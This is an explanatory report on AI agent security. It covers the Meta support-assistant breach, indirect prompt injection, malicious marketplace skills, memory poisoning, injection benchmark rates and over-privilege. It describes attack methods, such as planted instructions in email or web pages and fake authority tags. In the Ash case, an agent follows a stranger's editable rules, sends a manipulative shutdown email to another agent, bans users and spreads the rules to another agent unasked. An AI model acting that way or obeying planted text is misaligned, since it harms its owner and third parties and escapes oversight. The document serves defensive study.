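Much of this is an older problem in computer security called the confused deputy, in which someone tricks a program into using its own authority for them. The programmer Norm Hardy described the classic example in 1988. A compiler, which turns a programmer's code into a runnable program, had permission to write to a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. The folder also held the billing records. A user told the compiler to save output under the name of the billing file, and it overwrote the records. The user did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it did not check whose permission it was using.

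Ash was in much the same position with Wendler's permissions. Jannali had no access to the mailbox and never stole a password. He asked Ash, which did have access, and it searched the mailbox with its own credentials. On the mail server, this would have looked like normal use by the agent, so a better password would not have helped.

The usual remedy is to make the program act with the authority of the person who made the request. A mailbox search requested by Jannali would then have returned his four emails, however he worded the request. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants that deal with several people, describes similar systems that keep a record of each person's identity, authority and access to resources, and log each action under the person whose authority it used. The unsolved problems it lists include what to do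 when two people with authority disagree and how to keep track of who is acting for whom as more people and agents join.

An agent can also repeat private information already in its context or memory files without using a tool, so limiting its tools would not by itself prevent disclosure.

### Meta's support assistant

In mid-2026 something similar happened to thousands of Instagram users. Meta (2026) had introduced an AI support assistant in March to resolve account problems "from start to finish." On Facebook it could reset passwords and change privacy and profile settings, and Meta planned to bring these actions to Instagram. Meta had also begun offering it to some people in the United States and Canada who couldn't log in to either service. Meta's product page *Customer support* also lists helping people regain access and changing their contact information. These permissions are far narrower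 than shell access, but anyone who controls password resets can give someone else control of an account.

Outsiders asked the assistant for help with accounts that belonged to other people, and it sent them what they needed to reset the passwords. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated June 5, says this happened because the system did not properly verify that the email address a person supplied was the one on the account. Meta maintains that the AI tool itself "functioned as intended" and that the bug was in separate code.

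The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected by the breach, which began on April 17 and was discovered on May 31. The total may be somewhat too high. In the Nebraska letter, Meta calls its figure of 37 users in that state an upper bound because the rightful owners may have requested some of the resets, and the same probably applies to the national figure. The start date is less certain, because Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, cites a 404 Media report that, according to hackers' messages on Telegram, the weakness had existed for several months.

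The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that the compromised accounts included a dormant Obama White House profile and a senior US Space Force sergeant's profile. Tangermann considered the connection unclear. The sources also disagree about two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code. Meta says the intruders could log in only to accounts without it, whereas Tangermann reports that a changed email address let them complete this step too. Meta has the login records, but it also has an interest in people believing the milder version.

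Meta says it disabled the tool on the day it discovered the problem and canceled the reset links the tool had issued. It put the affected accounts behind a security check and told their owners to reset their passwords. It intended to repair the missing check before relaunching the tool, and it began reviewing similar recovery systems on its other platforms. According to the Maine listing, Meta notified users on June 19.

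The problem may have continued after Meta first announced a fix on Monday, June 1. More users reported losing their accounts the next day, and members of the hackers' Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked, according to The Next Web. *Hackers continue to exploit Meta's AI agents* (Hutchinson, 2026) also described reports that takeovers were still possible. But some of those users may have been discovering earlier thefts, and people who sell stolen accounts have a reason to say that their method still works.

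In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that a repair of this kind misses the point because there are many other such tactics, nobody can block them as a class, and chatbots are not trustworthy enough for this job. He is probably right about decisions that depend on the chatbot's judgment, but if Meta's account is accurate, this one did not have to. Ordinary code can compare two email addresses and withhold the link if they don't match, even if someone has persuaded the chatbot to request it.

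Such a strict rule blocks both thieves and some of the people the tool was meant to serve, because some users who are locked out of Instagram have also lost the email address on file. Doug and Mira would likewise have refused the real Andy if he had written to them from a new address.

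## How can text that an agent reads take control of it?

An attacker can misuse an agent without talking to it by planting instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads while working for its owner. This is called an indirect prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test on the company's own browser agent, in which a user asked for an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent came across an email with planted instructions and instead sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation.

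### One sequence of tokens

The model in this test received the user's request, the developer's instructions and the email's text in one context. The software around the model splits the context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. The word "send" starts out as the same numbers whether the owner or a stranger wrote it.

The model's layers then repeatedly mix information from different parts of the sequence, so the email can influence how the model processes the request. The model predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. If the predicted tokens form a tool call, no separate component of a basic agent checks whether the owner or the email prompted it.

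Developers put role tags around each part of the context to mark it as the developer's instructions, the user's message, the model's own reasoning or the output of a tool. They also train the model to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's, and to treat tool output only as information. But the tags are tokens like the rest of the text, and they work only because training has made the model likely to treat each part according to its tag.

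In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much these tags affect a model's internal activity. They wrapped the same passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from that activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then applied it to a conversation about gardening that included some of the model's own reasoning.

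The classifier gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning when the tags were correct, 83% when there were no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as the user's words. The tags made almost no difference, so the model apparently inferred who was speaking from how the text sounded. Ye and colleagues found much the same in other models.

This confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. That is only a correlation, but style probably does play a causal part. In a related test, the researchers reworded attacks to remove the imitated style but keep the argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

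A confused model does not always obey, however. Most of the models that Ye and colleagues tested almost always ignored a plain command hidden in a web page. The researchers distinguish two possible reasons. A model may recognize that the command came from a web page, which should also protect it against new attacks. Or it may have learned in training that commands of this kind are usually attacks, which protects it only against familiar ones. The researchers think today's defenses rely mostly on the second.

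### What has changed since 2023

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when researchers mostly pictured a user typing the attack into a chatbot. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. They planted instructions in material that an application was likely to retrieve, and showed that this worked on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and it followed instructions there that the user couldn't see.

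Greshake and colleagues also anticipated much of what came later, including attacks by email, injected text that a model copies into its memory, and worms that spread when an email assistant reads a malicious message and forwards it to other people.

According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), early attacks sometimes succeeded just by adding direct instructions to a Wikipedia article, because models had not encountered such tricks in training. Newer models resist these better, and the most effective attacks OpenAI now sees resemble social engineering. They may look like routine office mail, with a plausible reason for each request. Outside researchers reported one such email to OpenAI in 2025. In testing, it worked on ChatGPT half the time when the user made a particular broad request about the day's mail.

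A successful attack can also do more damage now. Bing Chat could mostly mislead the person reading its answers, whereas an OpenClaw agent can run commands and send messages, often with nobody watching.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not work here

Programmers have dealt with a similar problem, called SQL injection. Many websites store data in databases that take commands in the language SQL. If a site pastes a visitor's entry straight into a command, the visitor can write text that the database executes. Attackers have used this method since the 1990s to steal or alter whole databases.

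Parameterized queries prevent this. The programmer sends the database a command with blanks in it and supplies the visitor's entry separately. The database treats whatever goes into a blank as a value, such as a name to look up, so it won't run the entry as a command even if it looks like one.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns security specialists not to expect a similar cure for language models. A database handles commands and values separately, but a model only predicts the next token. Developers can mark some text as data or train the model to ignore orders in it, but these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. The article concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Hardy's compiler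 was a confused deputy that could be repaired, but developers can only reduce how often a language model is confused and how much harm follows.

A visitor's name should never be treated as a command, but an owner may well want an agent to follow instructions in a document, such as the installation steps in a program's manual or a request in an accountant's email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that a policy allowing this would have to identify new instructions inside the data and then decide which ones the agent should follow. The paper leaves open whether instructions can be fully separated from data.

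### Is injection structural?

Shapira and colleagues call prompt injection a structural feature of these systems rather than a fixable bug. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) give a mathematical version of this argument in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They consider a model's decisions to refuse a request, use a tool or write to memory. These decisions may depend on what an untrusted text means, but they should not depend on irrelevant details of how it is written, such as an unusual encoding or a string of meaningless characters at the end. Pant and colleagues argue that a model can't guarantee this if it processes trusted and untrusted text together.

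Their proof starts with the problem of telling the two kinds of text apart. Suppose an ideal observer sees the model's internal representation of a piece of text and has to guess whether it came from a trusted source. If both sources are equally likely, the observer's lowest possible error rate is

*P* = ½(1 − *TV*)

where *TV*, the total variation distance, measures how different the representations of trusted and untrusted text are. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are indistinguishable. At 0.98, even the ideal observer would be wrong 1% of the time.

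Untrusted text contributes to the calculation behind each decision whenever the model pays it any attention. Training can't guarantee that the model will treat every wording of an attacker's message alike, because there are unlimited ways to write the message and training can cover only some of them.

Trusted and untrusted text overlap when they first enter the model, since they use the same words. Pant and colleagues assume without proof that the two also overlap in the later layers, where the model forms its decisions. This assumption is plausible, and the results of Ye and colleagues support it.

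A more serious limitation is that the theorem only concerns whether disguising an instruction changes the model's response. A model that obeyed a persuasive email however the attacker phrased it would pass this test, so the theorem is mostly irrelevant to the plausible office mail that worries OpenAI most. It also does not apply to systems that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or that let a program outside the model control permission to use tools.

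The main reply is that training can still make successful attacks rare. OpenAI trained a language model to attack its browser agent by trial and error, using a simulator to show how the agent would respond to each attempt. This automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's tests with human attackers, and it could get the agent to carry out harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the attacks that had worked and repeated the process. OpenAI says most of the attacks on ChatGPT that it knows of fail because the model refuses.

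The two sides disagree less than it seems. OpenAI itself expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully "solved" and compares it to scams on people, which persist although most people ignore most of them. Whether it is enough to make successful attacks rare depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. If one malicious email in a thousand worked, a person who received one would be fairly safe, but somebody who sent it to 10,000 agents could expect to control about ten. Ye and colleagues would add that training on known attacks may mostly teach a model to recognize those attacks, though training against an automated attacker that keeps inventing new ones should reduce this problem.

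### Web pages, mail and chat

An attacker who puts instructions on a web page has to wait for an agent to visit, but can improve the odds by getting the page ranked highly in search results or by posting on a popular site that accepts contributions from anyone. The instructions can be invisible to people, and Greshake and colleagues showed that they can also be inside an image.

Email is a more direct route, because anyone who knows the agent's address can send it text. An OpenClaw agent that checks its inbox every half hour will soon read the message, even if its owner is asleep. Other assistants face this risk too. Teaching slides from UT Austin cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that let a single email make the assistant send out the user's files.

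Calendar invitations, attachments, shared documents and group chat messages can also carry instructions. A list of approved senders offers some protection, but an approved colleague may unknowingly forward a malicious document. OpenAI advises users to give agents narrow instructions where possible. An agent told to summarize three particular emails has less reason to act on a fourth than one told to handle the inbox as it sees fit.

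### Skills from a public marketplace

Owners install skills because they want the agent to follow the instructions in them, so an attacker who publishes a malicious skill doesn't need to make the agent confuse data with instructions.

Most OpenClaw skills come from ClawHub, a public marketplace. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that publishing there in early 2026 required only one text file and an account more than a week old, and that nobody verified the publisher's identity.

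In the first large audit, described in Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026), the researcher Oren Yomtov and his OpenClaw agent went through every skill on the site. They found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which seemed to belong to a single campaign. A few days later, Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of a Chinese security company, extended the analysis and traced the malicious skills it found to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined a much larger collection in the spring.

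| Count by | Date in 2026 | Skills examined | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | About February 1 | 2,857 | 341 |
| Antiy CERT | By February 5 | Not given | At least 1,184 |
| Koi (update) | February 16 | More than 10,700 | 824 |
| Zhao and colleagues | April 20 | 66,157 | 627 |

*Technical Report* (2026) gives a lower figure of 76, but this includes only the skills its researchers had time to confirm by hand. They counted a skill again if someone had republished it under another name.

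The malicious share fell from about 12% in Koi's first audit to just under 1% in April. ClawHub was growing quickly, so a few busy attackers accounted for a shrinking share of its skills. The methods also differed. Zhao and colleagues used a program to pick out 2,473 suspicious skills, ran each in an isolated environment and then reviewed them by hand, so their total excludes any malicious skills the program missed. Two publishers accounted for 88% of the 627 malicious skills they confirmed. By July 15, all the skills from those two publishers were gone from the public registry, and only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable there, each with a warning label.

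These counts do not measure how many people installed a malicious skill. ClawHub's download figures are not a reliable estimate either, because the attackers inflated them, along with the ratings, to rank their skills above legitimate ones.

Most of the malicious skills delivered ordinary malware. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 703 of them from public registries and sharing sites for *MalSkillBench*. In 86.3% of these, the documentation listed installing another program as a required first step, and that program was the malware. Almost none worked purely by manipulating the model. In the campaign that Koi found, the malware stole saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and access keys for other services.

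The attack still relied on text to persuade its reader. Koi describes users who follow the installation instructions themselves, while Guo and colleagues describe agents that follow them. An agent with shell access can do the whole installation itself, leaving no person a chance to question why a video summarizer needs an extra program.

Some attacks are hard to spot because they combine harmless-looking text with harmless-looking code. Zhao and colleagues analyze a skill for editing presentations whose instructions tell the agent to run a backup script after saving. The script uploads the file to a stranger's server. A mandatory backup seems sensible to someone who reads only the instructions, and many legitimate programs upload files, so a reviewer can recognize the theft only by considering the instructions and the script together.

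### Memory and the shared constitution

An injected instruction normally stops affecting the agent once the text containing it leaves the context. But if the agent saves the instruction to its persistent memory, the framework can load it into later sessions as one of the agent's own notes. The note may not record where the information came from, and deleting the original text won't remove it. In tests reported in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a single email planted a lasting false memory without alerting the user in 87.5% of 56 cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4.

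In Case 10 of *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher named Negev suggested to Ash, an agent he did not own, that they write a constitution together, with rules for managing Ash's Discord server. They kept it in an online document, and Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file. Because Negev could still edit the document, he could change Ash's rules without touching its memory. An owner who inspected the memory file would have seen the same link as before.

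Negev introduced most of the new rules as holidays, days on which agents had to behave in a special way. One harmless holiday had Ash talk to different people in different styles, such as a pirate's. Another allowed Ash to send professional emails on request without asking for permission. On a third, the Agents' Security Test Day, Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down. Shapira and colleagues think the holidays aroused less suspicion than the same orders would have as plain rules.

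When Negev told Ash to check which day it was, Ash read the constitution and tried to follow its rules. It sent the agent Flux a manipulative email meant to make Flux shut down. Negev also added a table of banned members, with alleged offenses such as violence and privacy violations, and asked Ash to enforce it. Ash removed several people from the server, including Natalie Shapira.

Ash then gave the agent Jarvis the link to the constitution and explained the document, although Negev had not told it to and the constitution contained no such instruction. If Jarvis had also adopted the rules, Negev could have influenced two agents by editing one page.

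Ash accepted a stranger's document as a source of rules and kept returning to it after its contents had changed. But Negev directly prompted Ash to consult the document and enforce the bans, so the case doesn't show what effect the text would have had without those prompts.

### Why cruder attacks failed

In case 12 another researcher, Sam, tried much more obvious tricks on Ash, and none of them worked. He asked it to post a fake system announcement on Moltbook with encoded instructions for any agent that read it to send its identifying details to an outside email address and spread a false warning that a server was about to lose its data. Ash decoded the text, recognized its purpose and refused to post it. Sam then put similar instructions in a picture, which Ash read and rejected as a variant of the same attack.

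Next he typed fake configuration commands, claimed that they had switched off the safety filters and asked how to steal a car. He also tried more than 14 variations of invented tags that were supposed to give him an administrator's authority. Ash replied that "fake authority tags don't grant authority" and kept refusing.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that Ash was responding to the meaning of the requests, not their format. That fits case 12 but seems to conflict with the finding of Ye and colleagues that models judge who is speaking largely by style. Ash may have recognized the tricks. Encoded messages and fake administrator tags are standard attacks, and a model may well have learned in training to distrust them even if it cannot reliably tell who wrote what. Co-writing rules for a chat server looks like ordinary work, so it would not have raised the same distrust. This explanation also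 matches OpenAI's observation that the effective attacks have moved from crude commands to social engineering.

The two cases differ in too many ways to confirm this. Sam wanted help with data theft, disinformation and car theft, which a model might refuse regardless of who asked or how. Some of what Negev wanted was legitimate in itself, since server administrators sometimes ban people. Negev had also involved Ash in writing the rules. In a better test, the same person would request the same action in both styles, with the same number of attempts in each.

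If the explanation is right, a filter for encoded text and fake tags would mostly have caught attacks that Ash already resisted. It would probably have missed the constitution, an ordinary document in plain English. Saving a copy of the agreed text instead of the link would have kept Negev's later edits from reaching Ash, whether or not Ash could recognize them as an attack.

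## How often do injected instructions still succeed?

A single injected instruction rarely works against the newest models in their developers' own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the testing report published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, describes one test in which an attacker had a 0.2% chance of success with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. The figures for the previous model, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. In other tests, from none to more than 90% of the attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, depending on the attacker, the setting and the safeguards.

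### The Gray Swan benchmark

The 2.0% comes from a benchmark made by Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. It builds on a public competition in which contestants used indirect injections to try to make agents do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, deleting files or moving money. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the competition. Their group includes staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes that test AI. The July version of the benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which the testers picked because they worked on several models, so even the 0.2% is a success rate for attacks already known to work.

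Gray Swan regularly holds new competitions and adds the best attacks to the benchmark, which contained about 1,800 attacks by September. The table shows the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

| Model | July attacks | September attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
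| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

The September figures for Claude and Google's Gemini come from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, and those for the GPT models come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The two companies report nearly the same number of attacks (1,804 and 1,810) but used different setups. OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on, while the Claude models ran without their protections against prompt injection, so the comparison probably doesn't favor Claude. The comparison is also slightly out of date, because Anthropic announced an upgrade to Fable on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

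Opus 5's rate more than doubled between July and September, and Sol's rose by about a third, probably because the attacks got better and the scenarios changed. A rate from this benchmark measures a model against one collection of attacks, and it can go out of date within weeks.

OpenAI also runs its own test with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. Indirect injections from GPT-Red succeeded in 3.77% of attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and in 0.21% on Astra. OpenAI used the same approach to train Astra, so a low success rate on this test is less surprising than it would be against someone else's attacks.

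### The same model in different settings

Injection success rates for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, varied widely by setting. According to VentureBeat, 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment all failed, even without safeguards. When the model operated a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards on.

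Opus 5 did much better in the graphical interface. Its results vary more with the attacker. Each cell in the table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one succeeded. All results are with extended reasoning turned on.

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphical interface, July | 200 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
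| Browser, July | 10 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |
| Coding, July | 200 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Coding, September | 200 | 2.68%, 27 of 40 | 0.39%, 11 of 40 |
| Coding, September, stronger attacker | 200 | 90.93%, 40 of 40 | 18.21%, 40 of 40 |

The browser result attracted the most attention. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks had failed in all 129 scenarios, which is true only with what Anthropic calls auto mode, which checks both incoming text and the agent's actions. Without these checks, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios. Auto mode is part of Anthropic's own products, so someone who connects Opus 5 to OpenClaw would presumably not have it.

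Zero failures in 129 scenarios is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If 2.3% of all similar scenarios were vulnerable, a sample of 129 would still contain no failures about one time in twenty. In the September version of the test, auto mode again stopped every attack on Opus 5, but the testers had developed those attacks on an older model, Opus 4.7. Someone who could practice against Opus 5 with auto mode on might do better.

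The coding results are harder to interpret. Gray Swan tests coding with an automated attacker called Shade, which learns from its earlier attempts, and it trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios it then used for the test. In September, Gray Swan introduced a version with longer and more varied training, which broke every scenario. Anthropic regards this as a stress test rather than a realistic threat, since real attackers rarely get to practice on their target. That is fair, but the low rate in July must have been partly due to the attacker's limits.

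Part of the increase comes from a safeguard against misuse. Anthropic filters requests for signs of hacking, and when the filter flags one, an older model that is easier to hijack answers in place of the one the user chose. The coding attacks often triggered the filter. In the September rerun of the original attacker, Opus 4.8 supplied 57% of the valid responses that counted as Opus 5's, and 95% of those that counted as Fable 5.1's.

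The stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on the combined system, but never in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. This is encouraging, although the filter may have diverted the most blatant attacks and left Fable 5.1 with attacks that were easier to resist. Anthropic says the stronger attacker also succeeded against Opus 5 itself.

### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

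If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A single injection attempt against Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 79% after eight attempts and almost exactly 100% after 200. The test found 78.6% after 200, so the attempts were not independent.

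The probable explanation is that 17.8% is an average over scenarios of very different difficulty. Repeated attempts soon succeed in the easy ones but keep failing in the hard ones. This fits the 78.6% figure, which is 11 out of 14. Anthropic's later graphical tests have 14 scenarios, so all 200 attempts may have failed in three scenarios.

Opus 5's graphical test from July is an even clearer case. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, an average rate of 0.54%. By the formula, that rate should produce at least one success within 200 attempts in about two thirds of the 14 scenarios. But all the successes came in one scenario, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time.

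The formula is less misleading for only a few attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's success rates against an older model: 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. The formula predicts 38% for ten, which is close to the measured rate, but its prediction of 99% for a hundred is much too high.

Suppose that an agent reads thousands of messages over a year, that 1,000 of them are attacks, and that the average success rate is 0.2%, as for Opus 5 on a single attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 86%. At the other extreme, every attack might succeed against one setup in 500 and none against the rest. A randomly chosen owner would then have a 0.2% chance of facing a successful attack, however many attacks arrived. Both cases fit the same single-attempt rate, and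 a test that stops at 15 attempts provides little evidence about which is closer to the truth.

An owner therefore can't work out the risk to a particular agent from an average success rate. An agent may resist hostile messages for years if its setup resembles a scenario that was hard to attack, but if it resembles an easy one, one of the first few attacks may succeed. The same message will then probably work on other agents with that setup.

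Real attackers also change their approach when something fails, which the formula doesn't account for. Anthropic argues, however, that attackers usually don't know how their target works, and that each additional attempt makes detection more likely. This is a good argument when a company monitors its own product, but a weaker one when an OpenClaw agent goes through the inbox at night and its owner never looks at the log.

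### Higher rates on OpenClaw-type agents

Tests designed for agents like OpenClaw produce much higher rates. One is RedClaw-Bench, the 330-case benchmark from *AutoRedClaw* (October 2026). Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, failed 65% of the cases in each of the benchmark's two main parts. Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent, failed 26.7% in one part and 21.7% in the other.

In the planting part, an agent comes across a malicious instruction in a web page or file during an ordinary task. The attack succeeds if the agent copies the instruction into one of its persistent files or installs a malicious skill. In the trigger part, the instruction is already in those files, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries it out during a later task.

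The models tested, GPT-5.4 in Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, were older than those in the recent system cards, which probably explains some of the gap. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, the attack success rate per attempt fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5 within two months. But age can't be the whole explanation, because attacks on the same two models succeeded at most 1% of the time on AgentDojo, an earlier benchmark for agents that use tools.

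Persistent state seems to make injections much more successful, at least against Codex. RedClaw-Bench includes 30 conventional injections, which have to cause harm within the same session. Codex failed 23.3% of these, compared with 65% in the planting part. The difference was smaller for Claude Code, 16.7% against 26.7%, and with so few cases it could be due to chance.

RedClaw-Bench also defines success differently. It counts a planting attack as successful once the text is in the file, before it has done any harm, and saving notes is a normal part of an agent's work. A Gray Swan attack succeeds only if it achieves the theft or deletion itself. RedClaw-Bench's trigger attacks do cause harm, but they start from files that the agent has good reason to treat as its owner's guidance. A real attacker would need both steps. RedClaw-Bench tests them separately, with different cases, so 65% is not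 the success rate of a complete attack.

The framework around the model can make a larger difference than the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, planting succeeded in 62.0% of cases on OpenClaw but only 6.0% on SeClaw, the hardened variant. SeClaw was also less useful, since the same model completed 50.0% of the ordinary tasks on it, compared with 76.0% on OpenClaw. A framework from a well-known developer isn't necessarily safer. Codex was tested only on instruction files and skills. On those two targets, planting succeeded in 55% of cases on OpenClaw with the same model, GPT-5.4, and Codex did no better.

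Finally, the researchers' system tested each attack it generated on OpenClaw with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro and kept only those that succeeded. After 1,500 cases, about 20% of the planting attacks and 46% of the trigger attacks had passed, so the average generated attack was much weaker than the benchmark suggests. Some of the attacks that passed failed in the final evaluation on the same model and framework, where 81% of the planting attacks and 91% of the trigger attacks succeeded.

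Gray Swan also keeps attacks that have worked well before, so attack selection explains less of the gap between the two benchmarks than it might seem to. Differences in the models, frameworks and definitions of success probably matter more. How much each contributes will remain unknown until someone runs the newest models on RedClaw-Bench.

### Has training nearly closed the problem?

There is a good case that injected instructions now succeed less often than they did. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's browser test, attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 50.7% of attempts without safeguards, compared with 3.70% for Opus 5. The success rate of indirect attacks on OpenAI's models fell to an eighteenth from one model to the next. OpenAI also built a simulated message board containing instructions to leak private information or approve illicit access, and revised it repeatedly to get its models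 to comply. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. Injection may already be a smaller worry than the agent's own mistakes for an owner who has an up-to-date model and good safeguards and is not a specific target.

Between July and September, as Gray Swan's automated attacker improved, the success rate of injected instructions against Opus 5 in coding rose from 0.56% to 90.93%, or 18.21% with safeguards. An older model sometimes answered in Opus 5's place, which complicates the comparison but can't explain the whole increase. If a low rate can stop holding once somebody trains a better attacker, it offers little assurance to an owner whose agent guards something valuable.

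A more decisive test would run the newest models in OpenClaw with its default settings. Each attack would begin with a hostile email or web page and count as a success only if it caused harm, even several sessions later. The attackers could adapt to the model and its safeguards, but they would work on scenarios they had never trained on, and they would get thousands of attempts instead of 15. The testers would publish the result for every scenario, because an average hides the differences between them. If the share of broken scenarios leveled off at a few percent even as attackers improved, the optimists would be largely right. If it kept climbing, the low rates for a single attempt would mainly show that the attackers had stopped too early.

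Contests against live models would also help. Anthropic used to report on a bug bounty in which participants attacked its latest model directly, but it was still setting up the one for Opus 5 when it published the July system card. Measuring the risk in real use would require counting the hostile messages in ordinary inboxes and finding out which ones worked. This is difficult with OpenClaw because most of the records are on the owners' machines.

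## How much of the harm comes from permissions the agent did not need?

Tighter permissions would probably have prevented most of the damage in two of the nine harmful cases in *Agents of Chaos*, and some of it in three more. In the other four, the agent did the harm with little more access than its job required, such as access to its owner's mail. Excess permissions mattered more on one cloud service, where broad defaults let anyone who hijacked one agent reach all the others in the same account and region.

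### Permissions granted and permissions needed

The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated the principle of least privilege in 1975: a program "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (quoted in Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *SkillScope*).

If *G* is the set of permissions granted to the agent and *N* the set that its task needs, the over-privilege is

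*G* \ *N*

meaning everything in *G* that is not in *N*. The result depends on the task. An agent that clears out old newsletters needs permission to delete mail, but one that only reads them does not.

Suppose an owner wants an OpenClaw agent to read the day's mail and post a short summary to one account every evening. The table compares the permissions this task needs with those the agent typically gets if the owner installs it on a personal computer with the default settings.

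| | The job needs | The agent typically gets | What the difference allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Reading new messages in one mailbox | Whatever the login permits, often sending and deleting too | Writing to people in the owner's name, destroying messages |
| Posting | Creating posts on one account | A browser, with every account logged in on its profile | Posting, buying or changing settings elsewhere |
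| Files | One folder for notes | Everything the user's account can open | Leaking or deleting documents, copying stored credentials |
| Commands | None | Any shell command, without an approval prompt | Installing software, starting other programs |
| Its own instructions | Reading them | Reading and rewriting them | Lasting changes to its behavior |

A malicious email that took control of the narrow version could put false or private information into one post. In the default version, it could also empty a folder, copy passwords and write to the owner's contacts.

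### Why agents get more than they need

The owner of a general assistant doesn't know what it will have to do next week. If its tasks need the permission sets *N*₁, *N*₂ and so on, a single grant that covers them all must include *N*₁ ∪ *N*₂ ∪ …, which is usually far more than any one task needs.

People also tend to give an agent their own logins. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub. If the user logs it in with an older type of access token that covers all their projects, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can open. Summarizing one project's open issues takes only two read-only tools, so a token limited to reading that project would be enough. But that token would not cover the next task if it were to repair a failed build, which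 requires changing code, and a later task may involve a different project.

The agent could instead start with few permissions and ask for more as it needs them. The user then has to judge each request, but mostly wants to get on with the task. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, but someone who approves nearly everything is unlikely to notice an unreasonable request.

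Over-privilege is much older than agents. The same paper cites an analysis in which accounts on cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows that found 99.8% of them over-privileged. In ordinary software, much of this surplus goes unused because the program runs the same code every time. An agent chooses its actions as it runs, so it may use a permission that nobody expected it to use.

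### OpenClaw's defaults

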